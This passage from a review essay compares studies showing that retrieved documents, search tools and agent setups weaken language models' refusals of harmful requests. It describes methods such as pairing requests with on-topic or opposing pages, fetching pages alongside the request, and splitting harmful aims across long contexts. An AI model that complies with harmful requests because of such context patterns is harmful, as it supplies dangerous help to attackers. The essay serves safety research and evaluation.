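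The disagreement matters because adding the first document also changes other things. In the first study the instruction changes too, and in the second the model becomes an agent with a search tool. Going from one document to several is a cleaner comparison, at least in the first study, where the template was fixed. The further rise in that study suggests that the documents themselves have an effect, while the nearly flat result for the agents in the second study fits an explanation based on the change of role.

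One reason to give the flat result less weight is that it comes from one small model. Another is that the number of searches changed along with the number of documents. The extra documents may also have been less relevant. On a separate fact-checking dataset, the single-search agent found 26.7% of the right documents among its top five results, while the four-search agent found only 16.8%. A version with better search terms found 49.7%, and its safety scores were often slightly better than those of the ordinary four-search agent. But the claims in that dataset were harmless, so these retrieval figures don't show how relevant the documents were to the harmful prompts.

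### Results on newer models

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication. It compared four models answering alone with the same models answering from Wikipedia text, again retrieved with BM25. The questions included 919 from the Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark, which supplied most of the original study's questions, and 313 from StrongREJECT. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three runs.

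| Model | Benchmark questions, no documents | Benchmark questions, with documents | StrongREJECT, no documents | StrongREJECT, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.8 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.2 | 44.3 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10.5 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 5.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |

The rate of harmful answers rose with retrieval for every model on both sets. On a third set, made of prompts written to defeat refusal, the models already gave harmful answers 56% to 87% of the time without documents, and retrieval changed that rate little.

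The prompts in this study never restricted the model to the documents. The retrieval prompt described it as an assistant that "uses the provided documents", so the effect evidently occurs without the word "only". Both prompts also told the model to support "ANY" user instruction. That instruction may have raised the rates in both conditions, but it can't explain the difference between them.

Zhan and colleagues also tried removing unsafe documents from the search results of a Qwen-2.5-7B model that they had trained to search and answer well, without adding any safety training. The model's rate of harmful answers to the benchmark questions fell from 32.4% to 31.7%. A drop this small would be expected if most unsafe answers follow harmless documents, as the earlier breakdown for Llama-3-8B suggests.

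Indira Saravanan and Fraser report a less general effect. When the documents were on topic but did not contain the answer, four of their five models gave harmful answers about as often as usual, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly worse. This looks inconsistent with the original study, where a large share of unsafe answers followed harmless documents.

The type of request may explain some of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for information that Wikipedia contains and excluded requests to generate harmful content. The climate speech and the car-chase guide were writing tasks. A model can leave a factual question unanswered when the documents lack the fact, but it can always write something when asked for a speech, and documents on the subject give it material to work from. The studies also used different models and safety judges, so this explanation would need a direct test.

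There is less evidence on commercial models, the systems most people use, than on small open models. In the original study, GPT-4o's unsafe rate more than tripled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed close to zero. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* also found small effects in Claude Sonnet and o4-mini, where even relevant pages opposing the request raised harm scores by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, a restriction that limits outside research on these models.

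### The suspected gap in safety training

An and colleagues suspect that safety training did not cover synthesising sources. They suggest that relevant documents may make the topic seem unproblematic, and that once the model has started to answer, it tries to be helpful by drawing on whatever it knows.

This explanation is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as one. The experiments compared finished models, without changing what any of them had learned in safety training or examining what happened inside them. The explanation fits the results, but so would the simpler explanation that relevant text just makes a detailed answer easier to continue.

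A direct test would train a model to refuse in one kind of task and then check whether it refuses in another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with models that take images as well as text. "Grounding" here means locating something in an image, not answering from documents. After training to refuse harmful questions about images, the models refused harmful requests to locate things about as rarely as before. Training them to refuse harmful locating requests raised refusal in both tasks, but the models then also refused 55.0% of one set of harmless image questions.

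The parallel is loose, but it shows that refusal can depend on the form of the task, as it must for the conjecture to hold. It also shows that transfer between forms can be one-way, so learning to refuse while synthesising documents might carry over to questions asked without documents, even if the reverse does not.

Zhan and colleagues studied a case closer to retrieval, a search agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B. When they included harmful requests in its training, its harmful answers fell by more than 90%. However, they did not give the same model equivalent training without search, so the improvement could have come from additional safety training of any kind.

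An and colleagues also selected 50 questions that Llama-3-8B refused both with and without documents, and used automated methods to find added text that would make the model answer when no documents were present. Most of these attacks stopped working once the prompt contained retrieved documents, however many there were. If documents simply made the model more willing to answer in general, the attacks should have worked at least as well with them. However, such attacks are tuned to one exact prompt, so almost any large change to it might have disrupted them.

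## When the harmful answer is already in the context

Harmful documents were rare in An and colleagues' retrieval tests, but models gave unsafe answers far more often when one appeared. A common but ambiguous explanation is that models treat information in the prompt as acceptable to repeat because someone has already supplied it.

A model may repeat harmful text from a user's document because its developer intended it to. The developer may have written a policy that allows its models to translate or summarise whatever a user supplies, and trained them to follow it.

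The loss of refusal could also be an unintended effect of training. If safety training rarely includes examples of refusing to work on a document, a model might learn that the contents of documents are safe to pass on.

The effect may instead arise because copying an answer is easier than composing one, rather than because of permission. If a model was always willing to answer a question but did not know the answer, putting the answer in the prompt would raise its accuracy without any loss of refusal.

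### What developers' policies allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides disallowed content into three classes. The only prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, which a model must never produce, even by translating it. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for causing harm and private information about people. A model may produce it only when transforming text that the user supplied. Sensitive content, such as gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts and in transformations.

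The exception covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The model may use only material from the user's own text. It may not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions intended for harm. It also may not fetch the content itself, so a link or a title alone does not count as supplying the text. The rule has the highest level of authority in OpenAI's system, so neither developers nor users can override it.

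OpenAI illustrates the rule with two mild examples. In one, the user wants a German translation of a question about where to get cannabis. In the other, the user wants names and phone numbers extracted from an alumni directory. Neither example covers a weapons manual. As written, the rule seems to allow the model to summarize one, but a separate rule requires it to refuse if the user has revealed an illicit purpose.

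These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning the transformation rule, although both updates included other small edits.

The policy fits pasted text much better than retrieval. In a RAG system, a program finds the document, and the user may never have seen it. OpenAI's main reason for the exception, that the user already has the content, then does not apply. The Spec also gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, so any permission comes from the user having supplied the text, not merely from its presence in the prompt.

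Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models, addresses how a model should help the parties it works for. The company's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, lists these "principals" as Anthropic, operators who build on its API, and end users. A document is not on that list, so its contents presumably can't authorise a response by themselves. The summary also describes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, and supplementary guidelines on subjects such as jailbreaking. Under that approach, a model would have to use judgement when asked to translate a harmful text.

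OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a harmful translation from one of them doesn't prove that the model was following the rule.

### Whether models should transform harmful text

OpenAI argues that the exception adds little risk because the user already has the text, and ordinary software can translate it or check its spelling. Refusing would also make models less useful to people who handle harmful text for good reasons, such as content moderators, annotators and researchers. This happened with the Swiss court rulings, which some models refused to summarise.

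The weak point in this argument is the assumption that anyone who has a text can use it. Someone with a manual in a language they can't read can't follow its instructions. Translation software may solve that problem, but a language model still adds something if it translates better. Polishing can also add something, by making clumsy propaganda more persuasive or a scam email more believable.

OpenAI's limits address part of this objection by ruling out extensions of a harmful text, since an extension is new material. But they allow correcting grammar and forbid clarifying harmful instructions, and a single edit to badly written instructions could do both.

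Another argument against the exception is that human translators have professional codes that bar some kinds of work, which shows that a neutral task doesn't remove all responsibility for the content. But human translators can usually find out who the client is and what the translation is for, while a model often can't. This is one reason OpenAI leaves some misuse to monitoring and blocking outside the model.

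Chu and colleagues counted harmful translations and harmful extensions the same way, but OpenAI's rule would often allow the translation and forbid the extension. Some of the harmful responses they recorded for GPT-5.2 may therefore be what OpenAI wanted.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser use an argument much like OpenAI's to justify releasing their test questions and answers. They say the release adds no new knowledge because everything in it comes from Wikipedia. Yet their benchmark can count a response as unsafe when a model repeats the same Wikipedia content to answer a harmful question. The two positions are compatible because a researcher and a person planning an attack might use the same paragraph differently, but then the user's purpose matters more than the text.

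### How RAG-Safety-Bench isolates the answer

RAG-Safety-Bench supplies chosen documents directly to the model, whereas in most retrieval studies the search engine determines whether the harmful answer reaches it. To build the benchmark, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and write harmful questions that the articles could help answer. This produced 987 questions, almost a third about explosives. For the experiments, they used a balanced subset of 346, with at most 20 questions from each of 20 subcategories.

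Five open models received every question under four conditions:

- no documents;
- the "oracle" condition, with one article containing the answer;
- the on-topic condition, usually with three articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer;
- the random condition, usually with three harmless articles on unrelated subjects such as birds or gardens.

Another model checked the articles and found that the oracle article contained the whole answer for 200 questions and part of it for the other 146, and that none of the on-topic sets contained the answer.

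Claude Opus 4.7 then compared each response with a reference answer. It marked a response accurate if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or workable methods in the reference, even if it included warnings. Two human annotators agreed with these labels 95% and 96% of the time. The researchers also gave the models 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, an existing RAG test, to measure their ordinary skill at using documents. The table shows the percentage of accurate responses.

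| Model | Harmful questions, answer present | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful questions, on-topic documents | Harmful questions, random documents | Harmless questions, answer present | Harmless questions, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 84.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.9 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 82.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.9 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 90.1 | 5.3 |
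| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 41.0 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 91.9 | 9.6 |

Every model gave far more accurate answers to harmful questions when the article contained the answer. On-topic articles without the answer raised accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, and lowered Gemma's by 17.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the models that were best at using documents to give the most accurate harmful answers, but the correlation was negative, at −0.70. They suggest that larger and more capable models may have better safeguards. But five models are too few to establish a trend, since a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in five. The models were also close in ordinary skill, from 82.4% to 91.9%, while their accuracy on harmful questions ranged from 41.0% to 90.7%.

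The table better supports a narrower conclusion, that Llama and Phi must have withheld many harmful answers they could have given. Both conveyed the answer to only about 41% of the harmful questions, though they found most of the harmless answers. The harmful articles can't have been much of an obstacle, because Ministral conveyed the answer to 90.7% of the questions from the same articles.

The researchers measured harm separately, using three safety judges, and it was also highest for every model when the article contained the answer. Phi was the safest model and Llama the second safest, both without documents and with the answer present. Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe with the answer present. These results partly support An and colleagues' view that the safest model without documents will also be the safest with them. The top two models kept their ranks,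 but Qwen's safety without documents was a poor predictor of its safety with them.

Ministral conveyed more of the harmful answers than Qwen, yet the judges rated Qwen's responses as more harmful. Disclaimers may explain part of this. For example, Ministral described one detailed account of techniques for spreading misinformation as purely educational.

### How much of the jump is loss of refusal

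Accuracy rose similarly on the harmless questions, so the rise on the harmful ones doesn't by itself show that refusal collapsed. There was no reason to refuse the harmless questions, and Llama's accuracy on them went from 4.5% to 87.8% because the documents supplied answers it lacked.

A rough calculation shows how much ignorance could explain. Let *w* be the share of harmful questions that a model is willing to answer, and *k* the share of those that it can answer correctly. Its accuracy is then

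*a* = *w* × *k*

With the article in the prompt, Llama's *k* should be close to its 87.8% on harmless questions. Its accuracy of 41.3% then implies that it was willing to answer about 47% of the harmful questions (0.413 / 0.878). If it was just as willing without documents, it would have needed to know only about 14% of the answers to reach its accuracy of 6.4% (0.064 / 0.470). That is quite possible for a small model, so Llama's whole jump in accuracy could have happened without any loss of refusal. For Phi, the same calculation gives about 23%.

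At least some of Qwen's refusals disappeared when it had the article. With the article present, Qwen was about as accurate on harmful questions as on harmless ones, so it must have been willing to answer nearly all of them. Without the article, it refused outright in one of the paper's examples to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, a question it answered directly when the article was included.

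The judged-harm results are a better guide to willingness, because a judge can flag a harmful response even if its facts are wrong. The rise in judged harm for all five models therefore suggests that something besides missing knowledge was involved. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a judge may be more likely to flag a specific answer than a vague one.

Judged harm generally increased most for radiological weapons, explosives, drugs, chemical weapons, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that these subjects usually require technical knowledge, which would explain why having the answer made such a difference. However, Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm, where a lack of technical knowledge seems less likely to be an obstacle.

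### Documents on the subject but without the answer

With on-topic articles, only Qwen became clearly more harmful, although Phi's judged harm also rose slightly. Qwen's accuracy barely changed, from 15.9% to 17.3%, so most of its additional harmful responses must have lacked the specific answer in the reference. The chemical-agent question shows how this could happen. With on-topic articles, Qwen said that they did not contain the details, then listed general considerations for carrying out the task. With random articles, it said only that the information was missing. Copying can't explain the on-topic response, because the articles did not contain the answer.

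The instruction to use only the documents, which the no-document condition lacked, may have hidden a similar effect in other models. A model that followed it had to report that it could not answer from the on-topic articles, even if it would otherwise have complied. Letting the models also use their own knowledge would have better tested whether the subject alone weakens refusal.

The oracle condition also used one article, while the on-topic condition usually used three. If additional documents make models less safe, as An and colleagues found, the extra articles would have reduced the difference between the two conditions, so the number of documents probably doesn't explain why the oracle condition was worse.

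Length is a bigger problem for the random condition. Each article could contribute up to 12,000 characters, but in the one full record the paper prints, the random articles total only 8,261 characters, including one entry of 32, while the on-topic articles total 33,864. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone does not make models unsafe. If other records look like this one, their random contexts were often too short to test that properly.

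### Refusals and the judges' disagreements

Of the 6,920 responses, 4,065 went to the automatic sorter as possible refusals. The share it attributed to missing information was generally higher with on-topic articles and higher still with random ones.

Phi's responses to one question show the change. The question was about a method of causing fatal car accidents described in a particular book. Without documents, Phi refused and called the subject harmful. With random articles, it replied that the articles were about gardening and did not mention the book. Both responses are safe, but the second reports an inability to answer instead of refusing on safety grounds. Some responses cited both harm and missing information, and the sorter put these under "other", along with many that the researchers considered ordinary safety refusals.

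Refusals are easiest to interpret in the oracle condition, where the article contains at least part of the answer. Even there, a response can be neither harmful nor a refusal, as many were across the benchmark. For example, when asked about intercepting network traffic, Phi warned that doing so without authorisation was illegal and then explained how to protect a network against it.

The three judges flagged 14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6% of responses overall, but they differed much more on some subjects. ShieldGemma, Google's judge, flagged 4.2% of responses about cyberattacks, while the other two flagged 24.0% and 22.2%. LlamaGuard, Meta's judge, flagged 8.2% of responses about assault, while the others flagged 26.0% and 23.0%.

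When the researchers added the accuracy labels as a fourth rating, agreement across all four was 0.56 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. The accuracy labels agreed most with WildGuard, the judge from the research institute Allen AI, at 0.67. The finding of higher harm in the oracle condition does not depend on a single judge, but a ranking of subjects by how dangerous they are would depend on which judge was used.

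### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A jump when the answer is present fits all three versions of the permission idea. A model would produce it if it had a policy of passing on supplied text, had a habit of trusting documents, or only needed something to copy. OpenAI's policy is unlikely to be the cause in RAG-Safety-Bench, because none of the five models came from OpenAI. Their developers might have trained them on similar rules, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

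Researchers could test for a policy by keeping the text the same and changing who supplied it and what the user wanted. A model following OpenAI's rule should summarise a harmful text that the user pasted, but refuse to add a missing step. It should also be stricter when a search tool fetched the text. A model with only a general habit should treat a user's text and a search result the same way, as long as both prompts looked like ordinary document work.

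To test the copying explanation, researchers would need questions that the model can already answer. They could find these by asking a version of the model without safety training. They would then ask the normal model the same questions with and without the article. If the article still reduced refusal, the reason could not be that it supplied knowledge the model lacked.

Copying might also matter because it takes less work, even when the model could answer without the document. Researchers could test this by presenting the same facts in one sentence, spread across an article, or in another language. If harmful compliance fell as the work increased, copying would be a better explanation than a policy. They would need harmless questions with the same layouts as a control, since a model may fail to find facts that are spread out. Spreading out harmful material may also make the harm harder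 for the model to detect, which would increase compliance.

### Harmful aims that a model must infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied this complication using harmful aims instead of harmful answers. They tested 15 recent models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the context stated the whole request. In the others, it contained only separate pieces, and the model had to combine them to work out the aim. The user's final question was neutral in every condition.

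Nearly all the models avoided full compliance almost every time the context stated the harmful aim. When they had to infer the aim, they avoided full compliance only about half the time on average, and less often in long contexts. The size of this gap varied widely between models. The researchers counted a response as a failure only if it completely fulfilled the harmful request, so these figures don't show how often models gave partial help.

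The models accurately reconstructed harmless aims that the researchers had divided in similar ways, so difficulty in piecing the aim together does not seem to explain the gap. Giving the models more reasoning effort improved refusal, apparently in part because they recognised the harm more often, but it used more computation and did not eliminate the failures.

This result counts against the broadest form of the permission idea. If models treated everything in the context as permitted, they should have accepted a plainly stated harmful aim, but they usually rejected it, even when it was surrounded by a long text. The comparison with RAG-Safety-Bench is imperfect, though, because safety training teaches models to recognise harmful requests, while a Wikipedia article containing a harmful answer looks like reference material.

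## Relevant pages that warn against harm and still raise compliance

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages, some of which oppose what the request asks for. The opposing pages raised the average harm score of seven of the eight open models tested, although such pages give a model no answer to copy and some reason to refuse.

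To find the pages, the researchers used one language model to write search queries and GPT-4 to rate each result from 1 to 5 for relevance and stance. Relevance is how closely the page matches the subject of the request, and stance is how much the page would help as a response. A page rated 1 for stance opposes the act or warns against it, a page rated 2 discusses the subject without providing what was requested, and a page rated 5 provides it in full. The researchers kept pages with a relevance of at least 3 and looked for one page at each stance rating for every request.

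A human annotator rescored 300 pages and agreed fairly well with GPT-4's scores (weighted kappa of 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance). But "opposing" pages were not always harmless. Many of the disagreements involved pages that had a defensive purpose but still contained operational detail, and Llama Guard flagged 18.8% of the pages with the lowest stance scores as unsafe.

### Four ways to present the same page

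Each model received the requests under four conditions:

- request alone, with no page;
- pasted, with the text of the page in the prompt, followed by the request;
- fetched together, where one message contains both the web address and the harmful request, and the model calls a tool to get the page before it answers;
- fetched first, where the model gets the page in response to a harmless message and the harmful request comes in the next one.

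The researchers saved the pages in advance, so the text was the same each time. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average scores across all stances.

| Model | Request alone | Pasted | Fetched first | Fetched together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 2.81 | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 2.82 | 3.07 |
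| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.17 | 2.46 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.05 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.66 |

Most of the increase came from having the page in the context at all. Pasting it raised the average by 0.67, and fetching it together with the request added another 0.19. The share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched the page together with the request.

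Granite's three scores with a page were almost identical, regardless of how the page arrived. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama scored slightly higher with a pasted page than with a fetched one, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Llama's score for fetching together is hard to interpret because 47% of its responses in that condition (699 of 1,479) were further tool calls instead of answers. Most of these calls tried to fetch a page again, and 124 named tools that did not exist. GPT-4o scored these calls along with the ordinary answers. Nawal and colleagues argue that including them did not lower Llama's score, because invented calls with harmful contents scored high.

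### Relevance, commitment and stance

Nawal and colleagues break down the harm added by a relevant page as

ΔH = α + βB + γs

Here ΔH is the increase in the average score over the average for the request alone. B is 1 if the model fetches the page together with the harmful request, and 0 otherwise. The stance s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a page that provides everything requested. Each coefficient is a difference between two averages.

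- Commitment, β, is the score for fetching together minus the score for fetching first: 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22.
- Stance, γ, compares the most helpful pages with the opposing ones when the model fetches both together with the request: 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66.
- Relevance, α, is what remains when the page opposes the request and the model fetched it first. The paper gives no figure for this, but the formula implies 2.25 − 1.80 − 0.22 = 0.23.

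Take a page in the middle of the stance scale (s = 0.5) that the model fetches together with the request. The formula gives

ΔH = 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.78

so the predicted score is 1.80 + 0.78 = 2.58. The measured score was 2.71.

The formula fits less well for pages that discuss the subject without providing what was requested. It predicts an average of 2.42 for these pages, but the measured average was 2.73, because the effect of stance is not linear. The averages, from the opposing pages to the most helpful ones, were 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91. Pages that only discuss the subject therefore produced more than four-fifths of the increase that came with pages providing everything. But different stances require different pages, so length or type of source may explain some of the pattern.

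### Opposing pages and irrelevant pages

The opposing pages raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, an increase of 25%. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. The percentage measures the change in the average score, not in the number of harmful responses, and it depends on the scale starting at 1. If a full refusal counted as 0, the same change would be from 0.80 to 1.25, an increase of 56%.

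The increase was statistically reliable for five models, and Gemma's score fell slightly. The size of the effect is less certain for the four Qwen models. For each one, the difference between the published averages is above the published confidence interval, perhaps because the two calculations used different sets of requests.

The researchers then replaced the relevant pages with pages about other risky subjects (malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA, or a security flaw in Linux). The average score fell to 1.72, just below the score with no page, so a dangerous subject in the context and the instruction to answer from the page were not enough to raise the average. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B still scored 0.2 to 0.3 higher than they did with the request alone.

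Part of this fall may occur because the model cannot do the task with the page it is given. A model that has to write a threatening letter from a page about cash machines can reply that the page does not cover the subject, and that reply would get a low harm score.

### Where the harmful content comes from

One of the paper's examples paired a request for a bomb threat with a fire-safety guide to evacuating a building and recording the details of a threat. Qwen2.5-14B refused the request when it was given without the guide. With the guide in its context, it wrote a threat in the first person, followed by a note that such messages are illegal. As with the climate speech, the page covered the subject but did not contain the requested text.

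Nawal and colleagues looked for the source of harmful content in the responses of two Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. Pages that warned against harm made the response more harmful for 26 requests in one model and 28 in the other. In those cases, the pages scored about 2 on the harm scale and the responses scored above 4. Almost 90% of the three-word sequences in the responses did not appear in the page.

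The researchers also disabled refusal in the same models and asked for the same content without a page. In 21 of 25 cases, the response to the opposing page shared more vocabulary with this unrestricted answer than with the page. This is good evidence that the models were not copying the page, but weaker evidence that the page "activated" stored knowledge, as the paper proposes, because two bomb threats will share vocabulary whatever prompted them.

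Another test measured the probability that the model would begin its response with a typical refusal word. For Qwen2.5-7B, this fell from 0.83 to 0.18 when an opposing page was present. It rose back to 0.65 when the researchers replaced the words about the harmful subject and kept the warnings. So the subject matter seems to weaken refusal, and the warnings seem to do little to preserve it. But the list of refusal words included "I" and "Unfortunately", which could just as well begin a statement that the page lacks the answer. The paper also says this test used 50 cases where the page increased harm, although it counts only 26 and 28 such cases in the pool they came from.

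### Commitment to a task already begun

The gap of 0.22 between fetching together and fetching first needs a different explanation, since the page is the same in both. Nawal and colleagues attribute the gap to commitment bias. They argue that once a model has acted on a harmful request by fetching a page for it, it becomes less likely to refuse and more likely to finish the task.

They tested several alternative explanations on six models, using the most helpful pages. With these pages, fetching before making the harmful request lowered the score by 0.29. To test whether the extra message gave the model another chance to refuse, they put a harmless exchange before the combined request, which lowered the score by only 0.10. To test whether the page lost influence as the conversation went on, they added an unrelated question between the fetch and the harmful request. This lowered the score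 by a further 0.11, and adding a second question made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, pasting the page with the markings of a tool result produced lower scores than a real fetch in eight of nine models.

The tests do not account for the order of the prompt. When the model fetches the page together with the request, the page comes between the request and the answer. In the pasted and fetched-first conditions, the harmful request comes last. Those two conditions have nearly the same average (2.47 and 2.44), as expected if refusal depended on how recently the model had read the request.

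*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) supports this alternative for models that process images as well as text. It proposes that the harmful intent becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response restored some refusals. The paper also proposes that the model prioritizes reporting what its tools found, an explanation closer to commitment.

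Some refusal may also disappear before the model has taken any action that could commit it to the task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful tasks when tools were merely available, and fewer still when the prompt told them to act. Tool availability could explain some of the gap between fetching and pasting, but it can't explain the gap between fetching together and fetching first, because the tool was available in both of those conditions.

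A tool call also doesn't always mean that the model has agreed to help. The prompt in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* told models to call the tool before responding, so they had little opportunity to refuse first. In the same researchers' follow-up, *Before Retrieval Begins*, models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. The average rate of harmful responses after such calls was 74.5%, but models may have called the tool mostly for requests they would have answered anyway.

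### Earlier results on agents

Yu and colleagues had already found that models refuse less often when given a search tool. They compared five models answering alone with agents built on the same models. On 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, a standard test set, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 68% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 98% to 79% for Gemma-3-4B, from 95% to 81% for Mistral-7B and from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini. The software around the model also mattered a good deal. With the open web, Qwen refused 55% of the prompts in one agent program and 82% in another.

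They also report that agents sometimes refused less often than "uncensored" versions of the same models edited to suppress refusal. But the uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts. The agents refused less often than the uncensored models mainly on questions about bias, such as whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, where a factual answer may be better than a refusal.

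Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. The results with irrelevant pages in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* contradict this. The two findings are easier to reconcile if Yu's agents always found something relevant. The agents always searched for material on the user's request, however many documents they retrieved, and the team never deliberately supplied irrelevant pages.

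### Larger and commercial models

The effect is smaller in larger models but does not disappear. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia access lowered the XSTest refusal rate from 99% to 68% for the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and from 100% to 94% for the largest (27 billion). The largest model's refusal rate fell further on SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, from 91% to 70%. The commitment gap in the Qwen models also decreased with size, from 0.41 for the smallest to 0.21 for the largest.

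Nawal and colleagues repeated both of their main comparisons on six commercial or very large models. Opposing pages raised the average score of all six, by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3 and less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages leave out copyright requests, because opposing pages on copyright usually discussed enforcement instead of the work requested. The exclusion is reasonable, but with copyright requests included, the average change would probably be negative for four of the six models. The averages for the open models do include copyright requests.

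Fetching together was more harmful than fetching first for five of the six models. Among those five, the gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.26). For DeepSeek-V3, fetching first was more harmful, by 0.37. All six models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

A model can also avoid the problem by not fetching anything. When the prompt suggested consulting the web but did not require it, Qwen2.5-3B called the tool for 85.1% of the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%.

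### Why the studies disagree about documents without the answer

Three studies measured what happens when documents are on the subject of a harmful request but do not answer it.

| Study | Instruction | Requests | Measure of harm | Effect of documents without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Use only the documents | 5,592 questions and writing tasks | One judge, safe or unsafe | More harm for most of 11 models |
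| *Relevance as a Vulnerability* | Respond based on the page | 320 requests, including writing tasks | One judge, 1 to 5 | More harm for 7 of 8 models with opposing pages |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Use only the documents | 346 factual questions | Majority of three judges | More harm for Qwen, slightly more for Phi, none for the other three |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Four of the eight models in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Opposing pages raised their scores by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Three models appear in both that study and RAG-Safety-Bench, and they responded to opposing pages in much the same way in each. Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more harmful, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did not reliably change.

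The agreement does not hold for pages that discuss the subject without opposing it, which are probably closer to the on-topic Wikipedia articles in RAG-Safety-Bench. Those pages raised both Gemma's and Llama's scores by about 0.4, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

Prompt wording could explain that difference, since "based on the content" restricts a model less than "only the provided documents". But it can't explain why An and colleagues found more harm with almost the same instruction as RAG-Safety-Bench, or why their results changed little when they also let the model use its own knowledge.

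The model's inability to find answers in the documents is a more promising explanation. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 questions when it has no documents. With on-topic documents, it says the answers to 60 questions are missing and gives harmful answers to 20 of the other 40. Its overall rate of harmful answers is still 20%, but excluding the 60 questions raises the rate to 50%.

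Something like this may have happened in RAG-Safety-Bench, where models reported missing information more often when given on-topic articles, and Gemma and Ministral withheld some answers that they gave without documents. A return to the baseline could therefore reflect both weaker refusal and more frequent inability to answer. Counting harm only among responses that do not mention missing information would be a rough check, since the documents also affect which questions end up in that group.

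Models' inability to answer would have lowered the harm rates in An and colleagues' study too, so it can explain the disagreement only if it was more common in RAG-Safety-Bench. It likely was, because all the questions in RAG-Safety-Bench were factual, and a model can more easily report that it can't find a fact than that it can't find a speech.

The results by harm category in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* give only limited support to the idea that writing tasks are especially vulnerable. Harassment requests often ask for a message, so they should have shown a large effect if that were true. Their average rose by 0.40 when the model fetched a page, compared with 1.50 for cybercrime. But those figures cover pages of every stance, and some of the cybercrime pages contained the technical details requested.

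Differences between the judges are less likely to have reversed a result, because each study used the same judge or judges with and without documents, but they could have hidden a small effect. On the five-point scale, the average rises from 1 to 2 when responses move from flat refusals to general information, while a judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe would probably record no change. A majority of three judges is also a stricter test than one judge for the vague, partly helpful answers that a model tends to give when its documents lack the details.

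The most informative experiment would give the same models both writing tasks and factual questions, each under the instruction to use only the documents and under the looser instruction. If Gemma and Llama, when restricted to the documents, became more harmful on the writing tasks but not on the factual questions, the type of request would explain most of the disagreement. If the looser instruction also made them more harmful on the factual questions, the restriction in RAG-Safety-Bench had been hiding the effect.

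## Many-shot prompting and the power law

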